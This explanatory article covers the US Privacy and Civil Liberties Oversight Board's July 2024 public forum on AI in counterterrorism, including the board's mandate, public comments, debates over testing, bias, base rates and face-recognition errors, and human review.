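# The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's 2024 Public Forum on AI in Counterterrorism

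## The board, its request for comment and the forum

The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) is a small independent agency that reviews whether the government's counterterrorism work respects privacy and civil liberties. On 11 July 2024 the board held an online public forum on how counterterrorism and related national security programs use artificial intelligence (AI). A senator gave a recorded keynote, and eight panelists then disagreed about how fast agencies should adopt AI and which safeguards would work.

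Intelligence agencies collect far more text, audio and imagery than their analysts can look at, and AI can sort through it. Most of the programs that do this are secret. If the software wrongly links someone to terrorism, that person may face extra searches, surveillance or worse, and may never learn why.

### The board's powers

Congress created the board in 2004, after the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 recommended one, and made it an independent agency in 2007. Its charter, *42 USC 2000ee*, gives it two main jobs. It advises the President and federal agencies on privacy and civil liberties, reviewing proposed and existing laws, regulations and policies on counterterrorism. It also oversees the agencies by continually reviewing what they do, including how they share information with each other.

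When the board advises on an agency's proposal to keep or enlarge a power, Congress requires it to consider whether the agency has established that the need for the power is balanced against the need to protect liberty, that there is adequate supervision, and that there are adequate guidelines to confine the power's use. This test bears directly on AI, and it puts the burden of proof on the agency. An agency that fails the test can still go ahead. Congress clearly expected that some would, since it required the board to list in its reports every proposal that the government carried out against the board's advice.

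The board's main strength is its access to information. It may obtain relevant records from any executive agency, including classified ones, and interview any federal employee. If an agency unreasonably refuses, the board reports this to the agency's head, who must then provide what the board considers necessary. This access does not extend to covert action. The board also cannot compel private companies to provide information on its own. A majority of its members can ask the Attorney General to issue a subpoena, and the Attorney General has 30 days to do so or explain in writing why not. This arrangement is awkward for AI because private companies build many of the models that agencies use, and the Attorney General heads the department that contains the FBI, one of the agencies under review.

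Nobody has to obey the board, which can't stop a program, fine an agency or compensate a person whom a system wrongly flagged. It reports to Congress and the President at least twice a year, and it can testify, hold public hearings and publish as much as classification rules allow. Publication can be slow. In December 2020 the board completed a classified report on how the National Security Agency (NSA) used XKEYSCORE, an intelligence analysis tool. By the time it had approval to release an unclassified version, three of the five members serving when the review ended had left, according to PCLOB's *Events and Press* page.

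The board has five seats: a full-time chair and four part-time members whom the government pays by the day. The President appoints them for six-year terms with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to one party. Three members make a quorum. In July 2024 four people held seats:

- Sharon Bradford Franklin, the chair, a privacy lawyer who had earlier been the board's executive director
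- Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist and former deputy US chief technology officer
- Travis LeBlanc, a lawyer who had run the enforcement bureau of the Federal Communications Commission
- Beth Williams, a former assistant attorney general in the first Trump administration

Franklin, Felten and LeBlanc were Democratic picks and Williams was a Republican one, so the vacant fifth seat could not go to another Democrat. The White House had nominated Tyler McGaughey for it. According to an article on Brewminate, the board had 25 staff at the end of 2023, including one technologist. That is very few people to examine AI across the intelligence community (the US agencies that collect and analyze intelligence, coordinated by the Director of National Intelligence). By early 2025 the board had lost its quorum, as Williams acknowledged in a talk that isoc.live summarized.

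### The request for comment

In a Federal Register notice of 23 May 2024, PCLOB (2024) announced the forum and invited anyone to comment by 1 July, ten days before the event. The board wanted suggestions both for the forum and for its future oversight. Its questions fall into a few groups:

- Current and possible uses. How does the government use AI against terrorism now? How can or should it use AI for targeting, behavioral profiling, signals analysis, intelligence analysis and prediction?
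- Performance metrics. What would effective ones look like for the intelligence community?
- Readiness to deploy. What standards do intelligence agencies apply before they put a tool into operational use, and are those the right standards?
- Threats from outside. What new dangers arise when adversaries use AI?
- Harm to individuals. Which risks to privacy and civil liberties does AI make worse? How might bias, unreliability or a lack of transparency hurt people, and how can anyone detect or reduce that harm?
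- Recourse. What can people, or agencies, do when AI malfunctions or turns out to be unreliable?

The last question on the board's list was whether intelligence analysts can "ever be sure that AI augmented analysis is correct". An analyst can check a translation against the original recording, but has nothing comparable for checking a prediction that someone will become dangerous. If the government acts on that prediction, nobody finds out what the person would otherwise have done.

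The questions on metrics and readiness also presuppose that the agencies had standards for deployment, which outsiders could not confirm. Few commenters would have had the clearances to answer, but commenters could tell the board what to look for, and the board could use its access to check.

PCLOB posted the comments online without giving a total. The filers included several well-known critics of government surveillance. Patrick Eddington, a senior fellow at the libertarian Cato Institute, filed *Comments of Patrick G. Eddington* (2024) on 21 June, putting questions of his own to the board. Two civil liberties organizations, the ACLU and the Brennan Center, jointly filed *Comment of the American Civil Liberties Union and the Brennan Center* (2024) on 1 July, the last day. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a research and advocacy group, filed the same day. EPIC (2024) took the firmest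 line on facial recognition, opposing any use of it for surveillance. The board posted a comment from the Center for AI and Digital Policy separately.

### The forum

The forum ran from 10 a.m. to 1 p.m. Eastern time as a public livestream. PCLOB had announced that the forum would help it "scope and define its oversight of AI-related issues". The panelists were helping the board choose what to investigate, so their statements are opinions and expert testimony, not findings about any particular program.

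Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, gave the keynote in a recording. He sat on the Senate's armed services and intelligence committees and was one of four senators who had published a bipartisan roadmap for AI policy that May. He spoke about performance metrics and Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to identify objects in drone video with machine learning. The military first used Maven to support the campaign against the Islamic State and has since used the technology well beyond counterterrorism.

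The eight panelists spoke in two panels. One of them, Jamil Jaffer, challenged the board on how far its authority extends. He founded and directs the National Security Institute at George Mason University's law school, and he had worked on national security law in the Justice Department, in the George W. Bush White House and for the House Intelligence Committee.

### The rules on paper in July 2024

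The government had detailed rules about surveillance data long before AI became a policy subject. Many of them depend on whether the data concern a US person, which broadly means a citizen or permanent resident. The two most relevant sources of authority are Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and Executive Order 12333. Section 702 allows agencies to target foreigners abroad without individual warrants and to compel US communications companies to help. A special court approves the program's procedures each year, but not individual targets. Agencies also collect Americans' calls and messages to these targets. Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, governs intelligence activities more generally, including much of the collection abroad that Section 702 does not cover. Under either authority, agencies must follow special procedures for information about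 US persons.

Those procedures cover collecting, keeping, searching and sharing data. They give much less guidance on the questions in the board's notice, such as how often a model may be wrong before an agency should stop relying on it.

The intelligence community had its own AI guidance. In July 2020 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence published six principles of AI ethics, on matters such as lawfulness, accountability, objectivity and human judgment, along with a longer ethics framework. The framework consists mostly of questions for the people who buy, build or use an AI system, such as what its purpose is, how they tested it, what biases they looked for and who is accountable for it. It was guidance, with no penalty for poor answers or requirement to show them to outsiders.

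Two civilian documents followed. In October 2022 the White House science office issued the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which called for safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and a human alternative to automated decisions. The Blueprint was not binding and made an exception for national security, where it said agencies might need different safeguards under existing policies, such as the intelligence community's 2020 principles. In January 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, released its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which sets out how an organization can govern, map, measure and manage the risks of its AI systems.

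Binding rules came from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, and M-24-10, the memo that the Office of Management and Budget issued under it in March 2024. The budget office gave agencies until 1 December 2024 to adopt minimum practices for AI that affects people's safety or rights. Agencies had to assess the AI's impact, test it in realistic conditions and monitor it in use. Where rights were at stake, they also had to check for discrimination, notify people the AI had harmed and, where practicable, offer human consideration and a remedy. An agency that could not comply had to stop using the system unless it obtained an extension or a waiver.

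The budget office left national security systems out of its memo, M-24-10. By law these include systems used for intelligence activities, military command or weapons, and systems that handle classified information. The exclusion covered the counterterrorism tools least visible to the public, but not every such tool, since an airport screening system need not be a national security system. The board had to account for its own AI under the memo, and its *Statement on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* reported no safety- or rights-impacting systems. An intelligence agency that ran such a model inside a national security system owed no equivalent account under the memo.

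To address this gap, Biden's order directed the President's advisers to prepare a separate national security memorandum within 270 days, with risk management practices for uses of AI that might affect the rights or safety of US persons and, in appropriate contexts, of foreigners. The deadline was 26 July 2024, fifteen days after the forum. When the panelists spoke, most civilian agencies had binding rules, while intelligence agencies had mainly voluntary ones, and the memorandum meant to replace those was not yet public. Biden signed it in October.

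### How far the board's authority extends

At the forum, Jaffer wanted the board confined to counterterrorism. Franklin held that its jurisdiction also covers programs with several purposes, as long as counterterrorism is one of them. This difference determines how much of the government's national security AI the board can examine.

Much of the statutory text supports Jaffer. Under the U.S. Code, the board's purpose is to review actions that the executive branch takes "to protect the Nation from terrorism", and each of its oversight functions has the same limit. Congress did not use the broader term "national security". The board's title for the forum was broader than the statute because it included "related national security programs", and its notice was broader still, asking about AI used to "protect national security" in general. On the statute alone, a model that agencies use only to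 study foreign submarines is outside the board's mandate.

For programs with mixed purposes, though, Franklin's reading is better. The board oversees policies and procedures "relating to efforts to protect the Nation from terrorism", and "relating to" is a broad phrase. The statute does not require terrorism to be a program's only purpose, or even its main one. Under a narrower rule, an agency could remove a program from the board's oversight by finding a second use for it. The board's practice also supports her reading, since it reported on Section 702 in 2014 and 2023 although agencies also use that authority against weapons proliferation and cyberattacks.

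It is unclear how much of a program the board may examine when the program serves both counterterrorism and other purposes. Its past reviews differ on this. The XKEYSCORE report covered only certain counterterrorism uses of the tool. A later PCLOB review examined how the National Counterterrorism Center handles datasets that contain non-terrorism information. In that review, the link to terrorism came from the center's mission rather than from the data.

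AI makes this question more pressing. Many newer tools are built on a foundation model, a large model trained on very broad data that users can adapt to many tasks. If one such model summarizes reports for three groups of analysts, working on terrorism, drug trafficking and China, the board has a clear claim to review how the terrorism analysts use it. But a flaw in the model itself would affect all three groups, and it is hard to see how the board could test the model for one group alone. In practice, Franklin's reading would let the board review a good share of general-purpose AI.

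It would still leave a gap, because an AI system that serves only counterintelligence could fall outside both M-24-10 and the board's mandate. Oversight would then be left to inspectors general and the congressional intelligence committees. The article on Brewminate proposed to close the gap by giving an AI oversight authority a mandate over all AI in national security systems, which the budget office had left out. That would require a new law, because the present one cannot be read that broadly.

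## The case for rapid adoption and the case for proof first

The panelists who wanted agencies to adopt AI quickly took their examples from software that helps analysts get through documents, while those who wanted proof first talked more about software that assesses people. This difference explains some of their disagreement. The rest is about whether an agency should have to show that a tool works before using it, and what agencies may do with Americans' data.

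### Moving quickly

Dean Souleles, a former technology adviser at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, described an analyst who starts the day with thousands of reports that came in overnight. Reading 3,000 reports at one minute each would take 50 hours, so the analyst already ignores most of them, and a keyword filter or the order of the queue decides which ones. AI should therefore be compared with these crude methods rather than with a careful human reader. Software that ranks the reports even slightly better would bring up warnings that now go unread.

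William Usher, a former CIA analyst, worked at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that grew out of the congressionally chartered National Security Commission on AI. His example was the Iranian nuclear archive, roughly 55,000 pages and 183 compact discs that Israeli agents took from a warehouse in Tehran in early 2018. Specialists had to translate and sort this material before anyone could say what it showed, and software can now do the first pass much faster.

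It's hard to think of a more favorable case for AI. The archive was a fixed collection that belonged to a foreign government, and its translations were easy to check. It also concerned nuclear weapons, not terrorism, so the board would probably have no authority to review such a project even on Franklin's broad reading of the statute.

Usher also argued that rivals were investing heavily in AI and that the United States should not restrict its agencies too early. Apart from competition, a good reason to wait is that rules officials write before anyone has used a tool rest on guesses about how it will fail, and a wrong guess restricts the agency without protecting anyone. The commission had gone further in 2021, calling for "ubiquitous AI integration in each stage of the intelligence lifecycle", a phrase that the ACLU and Brennan Center quoted to the board as a reason for alarm. But a rival's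 spending is weak evidence about any particular use. If China bought terrorism-prediction software that didn't work, the United States would gain nothing by copying it.

Jaffer started from the terrorist threat. Less than four months before the forum, Islamic State gunmen had killed more than 140 people at a concert hall near Moscow. For someone who expects attacks like that, delaying adoption also risks lives, so safeguards have to be introduced along with the technology. Jaffer wanted the government to build trust and security into AI through its purchasing and incentives for companies. For example, an agency doesn't need a new law to refuse to buy a model unless the vendor supplies test results and keeps logs.

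The weakness of this approach is that the only customer is the agency, which cares about security and accuracy because its own work depends on them but has less reason to pay extra to protect people who will never learn that the software flagged them. Jaffer's proposal also depends on whether intelligence agencies test commercial AI at all before they buy it, and whether they have any guidelines for doing so. EPIC wanted the board to find out both.

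### Asking for proof first

Clare Garvie, a lawyer at the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, gave the example of Faception, an Israeli company that claimed to read people's character from their faces. It sold a "terrorist classifier" without scientific evidence that it could work. More testing or better training data would not have fixed the product, because nobody had shown that terrorists' faces differ from other people's. EPIC made the same complaint about software meant to recognize emotions from faces and policing tools meant to predict which individuals will commit crimes.

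Miranda Bogen, who directed the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, worried about unreliable outputs and wider surveillance. Unreliable tools send investigators after the wrong people, but making the tools more reliable can widen surveillance, because agencies can then afford to watch many more people than before.

Alondra Nelson, a sociologist who had helped lead the White House science office when it issued the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, objected to secret agencies using opaque commercial software. The agency won't tell the public how it uses the software, and the vendor may not tell the agency how the software works. The ACLU and Brennan Center found an example of the problem with vendors in procurement records. The intelligence office of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) buys material from SITE Intelligence Group, a company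 that monitors social media, and the records show no requirement that SITE disclose its methods to the government.

Social media monitoring is also the best evidence that agencies buy tools before asking for proof that they work. The ACLU and Brennan Center recount that in 2020 a White House regulatory office rejected a DHS plan to collect more social media identifiers from travelers and immigrants, because the department had not "adequately demonstrated the practical utility" of collecting them. A year later, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence found that such monitoring had "very little impact" on the accuracy of screening visa applicants for terrorists. The FBI still bought 5,000 licenses in March 2022 for Babel X, a monitoring platform that offers analysis of the sentiment and emotions in people's posts. The bureau also listed "predictive analytics" as a desirable feature.

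The comparison is imperfect because the earlier findings were about visa screening, and the FBI uses social media for other purposes. Still, if the FBI had evidence that sentiment analysis helps find terrorists, publishing some of it would have been useful.

Some of the technical evidence against these tools is out of date. The ACLU and Brennan Center cited studies from 2017 to early 2024 in which language software missed irony and slang, or did badly in Arabic and Urdu. The models of late 2026 are far better at all of this, but they still don't have access to facts that aren't in the text. In 2020, police in Wichita, Kansas, arrested a teenager on suspicion of inciting a riot because he had shared a threatening screenshot, though he was trying to warn people. The police didn't use AI, but a program that read only the screenshot could easily make the same mistake.

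### What the written comments added

Eddington was the most skeptical of the commenters about predicting which individuals will become terrorists, calling the attempt "a fool's errand". He cited a 2013 Government Accountability Office report on airport officers who watched passengers for suspicious behavior. The report drew on reviews covering more than 400 studies. The reviews found that people detect deception from behavior about as well as chance, or slightly better. He also cited a secret FBI survey of some 200 terrorism cases, which The Intercept had published. The FBI concluded that it is difficult, perhaps impossible, to predict what will turn a given person to violence.

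The first finding isn't conclusive, because software might pick up patterns that people miss. The second is more damaging because a model has to learn from examples, and 200 cases with no common path to violence give it very little to learn from.

Eddington also invented a case to show how such a tool could go wrong. An FBI agent opens an assessment, a kind of inquiry that requires no evidence of a crime, on someone whom an informant has mentioned. The agent gives an AI tool the following information:

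- Within two weeks the person bought a rifle, 1,000 rounds of ammunition, *The Turner Diaries* and *The Anarchist Cookbook*.
- A search of Section 702 data and other classified databases shows contact with someone convicted over the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021.
- The agent saw the person at a gun show, talking to people linked to a white supremacist group.
- According to the informant, the group's leader tried to recruit the person, who promised to get back to him.

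The tool suggests that the person "may be on the path to radicalization" and that more invasive investigation is probably warranted. In fact the person is a doctoral student who studies domestic extremism and comes from a family of gun owners.

Every item in the file is true, and a human agent might well have reached the same conclusion. The tool lacked one fact, the student's research topic. The obvious way to prevent this error is to give the tool university records, then employment records, and so on. Garvie raised this problem at the forum. AI creates an incentive to collect more data, which conflicts with the principle in privacy law of collecting less. That incentive is hard to resist in cases like this one, where the extra data would have helped the student.

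Eddington proposed judging AI's performance by asking whether it can get its error rates below those of people, and whether it can get them to zero or near zero. Beating people proves almost nothing at tasks where they do little better than chance, such as detecting deception. Near-zero error is a much stricter standard that would rule out most software and every human analyst.

Even a very low error rate can be too high when terrorists are rare. Suppose an agency screens ten million travelers, ten of whom are terrorists, with a tool that catches 90% of terrorists and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It will flag nine terrorists and about 10,000 innocent people, so fewer than one flag in a thousand will be correct. An advocate of rapid adoption could fairly reply that narrowing ten million people to about 10,000 greatly helps an analyst. That is true if a flag only leads someone to take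 a second look at a file. If it leads to a missed flight or a search of someone's phone, the agency will have done this to about 10,000 innocent people to find nine terrorists.

The ACLU and Brennan Center didn't ask for near-perfection. They wanted agencies to refrain from using an AI system, or to stop using it, in any of three situations: the agency has not tested it sufficiently, it is unreliable or ineffective, or it creates risks to rights or safety that the agency can't effectively mitigate. They asked the board for in-depth investigations in five areas:

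- collecting and analyzing private communications, social media and other sensitive data
- screening travelers and immigrants
- face recognition
- identifying or recommending targets for lethal strikes
- protecting "soft targets" inside the United States

They also wanted the board to compile an inventory of relevant AI systems and publish as much of it as possible. It would show which systems agencies had exempted from the civilian rules as "national security systems", and why.

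They suggested measuring effectiveness by "meaningful gains in the accuracy of detecting or preventing terrorism activities". This measure suits a tool that scores travelers but works poorly for Souleles's analyst, because no one can trace a prevented attack to a better-sorted inbox. A fairer test for sorting and translation would be whether the software finds more of the important reports than the old method did. An agency can check this by having people read a random sample of what the software ranked low.

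EPIC asked the board to look at the whole life of a system, from the decision to buy it to the training of the people who use it. This included whether an agency starts with a narrow, measurable problem that only AI can solve, and whether there is a written justification. EPIC also wanted a named person to be liable for any decision based on an AI output, and analysts to treat outputs as leads for further investigation. Treating outputs as leads is close to what Souleles and Usher described, since ranked reports and translated pages are leads by nature.

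The commenters differed over who should make the rules. The ACLU and Brennan Center looked mainly to the board, while EPIC wanted the intelligence community's own framework strengthened and aligned with the rest of the government's. Eddington thought the rules had to come from Congress, because executive orders and agency guidance can change with each administration. This happened seven months after he wrote, when President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office.

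### Whether existing law is enough

Peter Winn, a senior privacy official at the Justice Department, took neither side and argued that existing law already binds AI. The Fourth Amendment and the Privacy Act restrain the government whatever tools it uses, so an agency that may not search someone's records by hand may not do it with software either. A practical benefit of this view is that nobody has to decide what counts as AI. The ACLU and Brennan Center faced that question with the Automated Targeting System, which DHS uses to assess whether travelers are a threat. The system relies on secret "targeting rules", and the public doesn't know whether AI is involved. Both groups wanted the board to examine the system either way.

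Bogen replied that automation can change whether a rule works as intended. An agency can follow a rule's wording while the protection it used to give disappears. In surveillance targeting, for example, some of the military's intelligence rules require a "reasonable belief" about a person's citizenship or location. The ACLU and Brennan Center asked how a machine-learning system determines whether it has met that threshold. An analyst can explain a belief and a supervisor can question it, but a model produces a score. Someone has to choose the score that counts as reasonable, and in effect that person is writing a new rule, probably in secret.

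How much existing law constrains agencies also depends on how they interpret it. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government generally needs a warrant to obtain a person's historical cellphone location records from a phone company. Intelligence agencies can often buy similar data from brokers. EPIC pointed to a partly declassified government report, which found that the intelligence community had no common interpretation of *Carpenter* and that some agencies had decided they could buy location data without a warrant. Winn is right that existing law applies to AI, but the agencies couldn't agree on what the law required even for a simple purchase of data.

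### Training models on Americans' data

Foundation models make the question of data harder because Americans' information can enter them in two ways. A company may have trained its model on the public internet before an agency bought it, or an agency may train or adapt a model itself using data it has purchased or intercepted.

A ban on the first kind would effectively ban commercial foundation models, since all the leading ones were trained on text that Americans wrote. Executive Order 12333 already lets intelligence agencies collect publicly available information about US persons under approved procedures. On Winn's reasoning, an agency could use such a model as long as it followed the same rules for its inputs and outputs. Garvie's principle counts against this, because developers gather everything for training first and find a purpose later. A reasonable compromise would be to allow the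 model but forbid analysts to use it as a source of information about named Americans.

The ACLU and Brennan Center warned that AI development could increase agencies' demand for commercial data, and that investigators might later exploit the training data without meeting Fourth Amendment requirements. They also feared that a model trained on location records and browsing histories could infer things about people's private lives that appear nowhere in the data.

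AI also complicates limits on retention. Agencies generally have to delete intercepted communications after about five years unless they find a reason to keep them. Even after an agency deletes the files, it has no simple way to remove one person's messages from a model already trained on them.

The critics' remedies conflict. EPIC wanted models to be trained on accurate and representative data but didn't want agencies to collect more, so it proposed that they assemble balanced datasets from what they already hold. But it also argued that these holdings are heavily skewed toward Muslims and other closely watched communities, and careful selection can't add people who are missing from the data. Training models on old surveillance data is also a form of the repurposing that worried the ACLU and the Brennan Center.

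### When a machine reads the messages

One argument holds that when software reads communications the government collected under Section 702, and no person does, it isn't a search, because nobody's privacy suffers until a human learns something. Email providers scan messages for spam, and few people feel that anyone has read their mail. The Supreme Court has also held that having a dog sniff a suitcase for drugs isn't a search, because the sniff reveals only whether there are drugs in it.

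A language model is unlike the dog because it can report anything it finds, including a person's illness, religion or politics. It can also read far more than any team of analysts could. The privacy interest therefore can't depend only on whether a person opened the message. If a model reads a million conversations and gives an analyst a list of 50 people, it has still examined every conversation.

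The statute's wording fits this situation poorly. For Section 702 data, Congress defined a query as the use of one or more terms to retrieve communications of or concerning US persons. Since April 2024, FBI staff have generally needed approval from a supervisor or a lawyer to search with a term that identifies an American. If an analyst types no name and asks a model to summarize everyone who seems angry about a war, the summary may describe an American whose name would have required approval. An agency could argue that no US-person query took place. This is the clearest illustration of Bogen's point about rules that stop working as intended.

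Courts have started to treat a search of collected data as separate from the original collection. In *United States v. Hasbajrami*, a terrorism case, a federal appeals court held in 2019 that searching stored Section 702 data could raise its own Fourth Amendment questions. In December 2024 the trial judge ruled that the FBI had needed a warrant for its searches. But people ran those searches, and the ruling does not settle how a court would treat a model that scans everything and flags only some of it.

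Automation had begun before the forum. The ACLU and Brennan Center pointed to an April 2023 opinion in which the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court noted that the NSA had automated the processing and searching of Section 702 data. The court also thought the agency might soon automate the analysis that picks out travelers for heightened scrutiny, with no human inspection. The two organizations could say only that the NSA was likely to be using AI in its surveillance under Executive Order 12333.

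By July 2026, critics were writing about a use of AI that had already begun. In *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, Patel (2026) argued that using large language models for such surveillance erodes the rules that protect Americans' civil liberties. Patel has written for the Brennan Center for years, so the paper comes from the same side of the debate and isn't independent confirmation. But its claim differs from the main complaint in 2024, which was that nobody outside the agencies knew what they were doing.

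The most sensible safeguard is probably to require approval whenever a model's output names or describes an identifiable American, which would restore roughly the protection that the query rule was meant to give. Requiring approval every time software processes a message would make even spam filtering and translation impossible.

### Uses to rule out

Garvie's example suggests the easiest prohibition, a ban on software that is supposed to identify terrorists from their faces. Agencies would lose no proven capability, because there is no evidence that the software works. EPIC went much further and opposed face recognition for surveillance regardless of its accuracy. It also wanted an explicit ban on AI making decisions without human intervention, especially decisions that lead to criminal sentences or lethal force. Under the ACLU and Brennan Center's standard, an agency could in principle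 keep a system if it tested the system properly and controlled the risks.

Eddington extended his doubts about prediction to drone strikes. He thought any AI system said to be able to tell a wedding party from a terrorist convoy deserved "the greatest skepticism". The framework the White House issued three months after the forum contained its own prohibitions.

The Center for AI and Digital Policy, another of the commenters, promotes a broader ban in the Universal Guidelines for AI, a 2018 civil society statement that would prohibit any institution from maintaining a secret profiling system. In counterterrorism, that ban would reach well beyond AI, since a government watchlist with undisclosed evidence is arguably a secret profile whether or not software helped compile it. Few people who work in intelligence could accept such a rule.

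The two sides disagreed less about ordinary document work. Neither Souleles's overnight reports nor Usher's archive requires a machine to decide who is dangerous or whom to kill, so most of the proposed bans would not affect either. Eddington, despite his doubts, wanted AI to search FBI case files for agents who had broken surveillance law, and to compare classified records with public ones to find secrets the government no longer needs to keep. Both tasks are technically similar to reading the Iranian archive, but involve the US government's own files.

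## Disputes over testing, bias, human review, transparency and redress

The panelists and board members disagreed about how well anyone can measure how often an AI tool is wrong or catch its mistakes. Both are necessary whether an agency adopts AI quickly or waits for proof.

### Measuring accuracy

Elham Tabassi, who led the development of NIST's AI risk framework, told the board that people still know little about how to measure the accuracy of AI systems, and that good laboratory results may not hold in use. Unlike a laboratory test, which uses a fixed set of examples with known answers, intelligence work involves blurry photos, new slang, targets who are trying to hide, and analysts who use a tool for jobs that nobody tested it on.

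Souleles's remarks at the forum about chatbot errors concerned the models of 2024, so they are now mostly of historical interest. The leading models of late 2026 are much more reliable, but they still make mistakes, and an agency can't predict from a general test score how many they will make on its own intercepted phone calls.

Terrorists are so rare that even a tool with a low error rate flags mostly innocent people, and an overall accuracy score doesn't reveal this. Suppose an agency screens 1,000,000 people, 10 of whom are plotting an attack, with a tool that flags 99% of plotters and 1% of innocent people. It will flag about 10,010 people, of whom about 10 are plotters, yet the vendor could truthfully advertise it as 99% accurate. A tool that never flagged anyone would be 99.999% accurate, since it would be wrong only about the 10 plotters. For half of its flags to be correct, the agency's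 tool would have to flag only about one in 100,000 innocent people.

The 99% detection rate is also hard to confirm. If the agency tested the tool on 10 known plotters, a tool that catches only 74% of plotters would still catch all 10 about one time in twenty (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is at least 99%, the agency would need about 300 plotters whom the developers had not used in training, and the tool would have to catch every one. The secret FBI survey that Eddington cited covered only some 200 cases. The FBI already knew about those cases, so a test on them can't show whether the tool would find the people the bureau misses.

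Bogen wanted agencies to compare the error patterns of systems with equal overall scores. For example, two tools might each flag 10,000 innocent people out of the million. One might flag 1% of every community, while the other takes half of its false alarms from a single community of 20,000 people, flagging one in four of them and about one in 200 of everyone else. An agency that looked only at totals would have no reason to prefer either tool.

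### What counts as bias

Souleles told the board that bias is neither good nor bad. After LeBlanc challenged him, he agreed that harmful bias exists.

His first answer makes some sense technically. Software that ranks reports has to favor some over others, and an analyst looking for bomb plots wants it to favor reports about explosives. But an agency that regards all bias as neutral has no reason to check who suffers from its errors, so LeBlanc was right to press the point.

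NIST prefers the term "demographic differential" for a difference in error rates between groups, because "bias" means different things in different fields. The narrower term helps separate the size of a difference from the harm it does. That harm depends on how the system is used, since a phone owner whose face isn't recognized can type a passcode, but a wrong match in a police search may send someone to jail.

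### Face recognition and wrongful arrests

Felten raised the puzzle of why police kept arresting people whom face recognition software had wrongly matched, even though NIST's tests showed the gaps between demographic groups shrinking.

In 2019 NIST reported that false match rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, although a few search algorithms showed no detectable difference. NIST still measures these gaps. *FRTE Demographics* explains that the agency compares high-quality portraits of two different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. It sets each algorithm to make 3 false matches per 100,000 comparisons overall, then calculates the rate for each group. Some groups get more false matches even with excellent photos, for example because the developer trained the algorithm on too few of their faces. Missed matches depend more on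 the photography, such as poor lighting of dark skin or a camera at the wrong height.

Overall accuracy is high. More than 350 algorithms have entered NIST's one-to-one test, in which software decides whether two photos show the same person. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* covered a newcomer that ranked 112th on border photos, yet missed just 1.08% of true matches at a setting that allows one false match in a million comparisons. Searches of large databases have improved too. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a vendor, reported that it had cut its errors on border photos by more than 40% since its 2025 entry. Although vendors advertise their best results, NIST runs the tests.

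Arrests based on mistaken facial recognition matches have continued. In July 2025, US marshals in Tennessee arrested Lipps, a 50-year-old woman, at gunpoint while she was babysitting four young children, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake launches $10 million* (2026). She spent six months in jail and is suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and a detective. McConvey's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman who spent six months* (2026) reported her allegation that the police treated the match as probable cause without corroborating evidence. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) covered another lawsuit and reported over a dozen such arrests in recent years.

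These are ordinary criminal cases. Nobody has a full count of the searches, so a dozen known arrests can't establish an error rate, but they do show that better algorithms haven't solved the problem.

Felten's two observations are compatible. NIST compares algorithms under equal conditions, while an arrest also depends on whose photos are in the database and what the police do with the result. According to NIST, most search algorithms compare the new photo with every face in the database, and a false match occurs unless all the comparisons fall below the threshold. If *f* is the chance that the algorithm confuses two people and *N* is the number of people in the database, the chance of at least one false match is:

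1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*

Suppose the police search for a culprit who isn't in the database, that the database holds a million people from the culprit's demographic group, and that the algorithm confuses two members of that group once in 100 million comparisons. The search has a 1% chance of bringing up an innocent member of the group. If the algorithm confuses members of the group ten times as often, the chance is almost 10%. If the database also holds five million members of the group, because the police have arrested more of them, the chance rises to 39%. Improving the algorithm would reduce all three chances, but the last increase comes entirely from the database. This is a serious concern for counterterrorism if EPIC is right that the government's holdings are skewed toward Muslims.

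Some investigative searches return a list of the closest faces even when none is very close. The FBI's system returns between 2 and 50 candidates. If the culprit isn't in the database, everyone on the list is innocent, and a better algorithm will put someone who looks more like the culprit at the top. NIST warns that a similarity score is not the probability of a match, so a detective can't treat a high score as near certainty.

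### Human review

Winn said the FBI tries to prevent such errors by having trained reviewers examine the array of photos the software produces and by requiring corroboration before agents act. Garvie objected that people confuse the same similar-looking faces that the algorithm does. In her view, a reviewer's agreement adds little because the software has already chosen the photos for their resemblance.

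*Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015), the best-known experiment on this, mostly supports Garvie. Participants reviewed candidate lists from a system that screens passport applications for fraud. With adult faces, they were wrong more than half of the time. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students. Specialist facial examiners beat both groups by 20 percentage points, so Winn was right to stress training, but even the examiners made many mistakes.

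Other research is more favorable to Winn's position. Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018), in *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, found that combining one examiner's judgment with the best algorithm's gave better results than combining two examiners' judgments. This would be very unlikely if people and software always made the same mistakes. However, the examiners and the algorithm separately judged pairs of photos that the researchers had chosen, whereas an FBI reviewer starts from a list produced by the algorithm.

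Agencies also don't always train the staff who use face recognition. In September 2023 the Government Accountability Office reported that only 10 of 196 FBI staff who had used a commercial face recognition service had completed the bureau's recommended course. The FBI's own system has specialist examiners, so Winn's account may be accurate for that system but wrong for the bureau's other searches.

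Corroboration is the most valuable part of the procedure, as long as it doesn't depend on the resemblance that produced the match. In February 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for robbery and carjacking. Face recognition had brought up her photo, and the victim then picked it out of a lineup. The victim's choice added very little independent evidence, because the software had already found someone who resembled the suspect. Two weeks before the forum, Detroit settled another person's lawsuit and agreed to stop making arrests based only on a face recognition match followed by a lineup.

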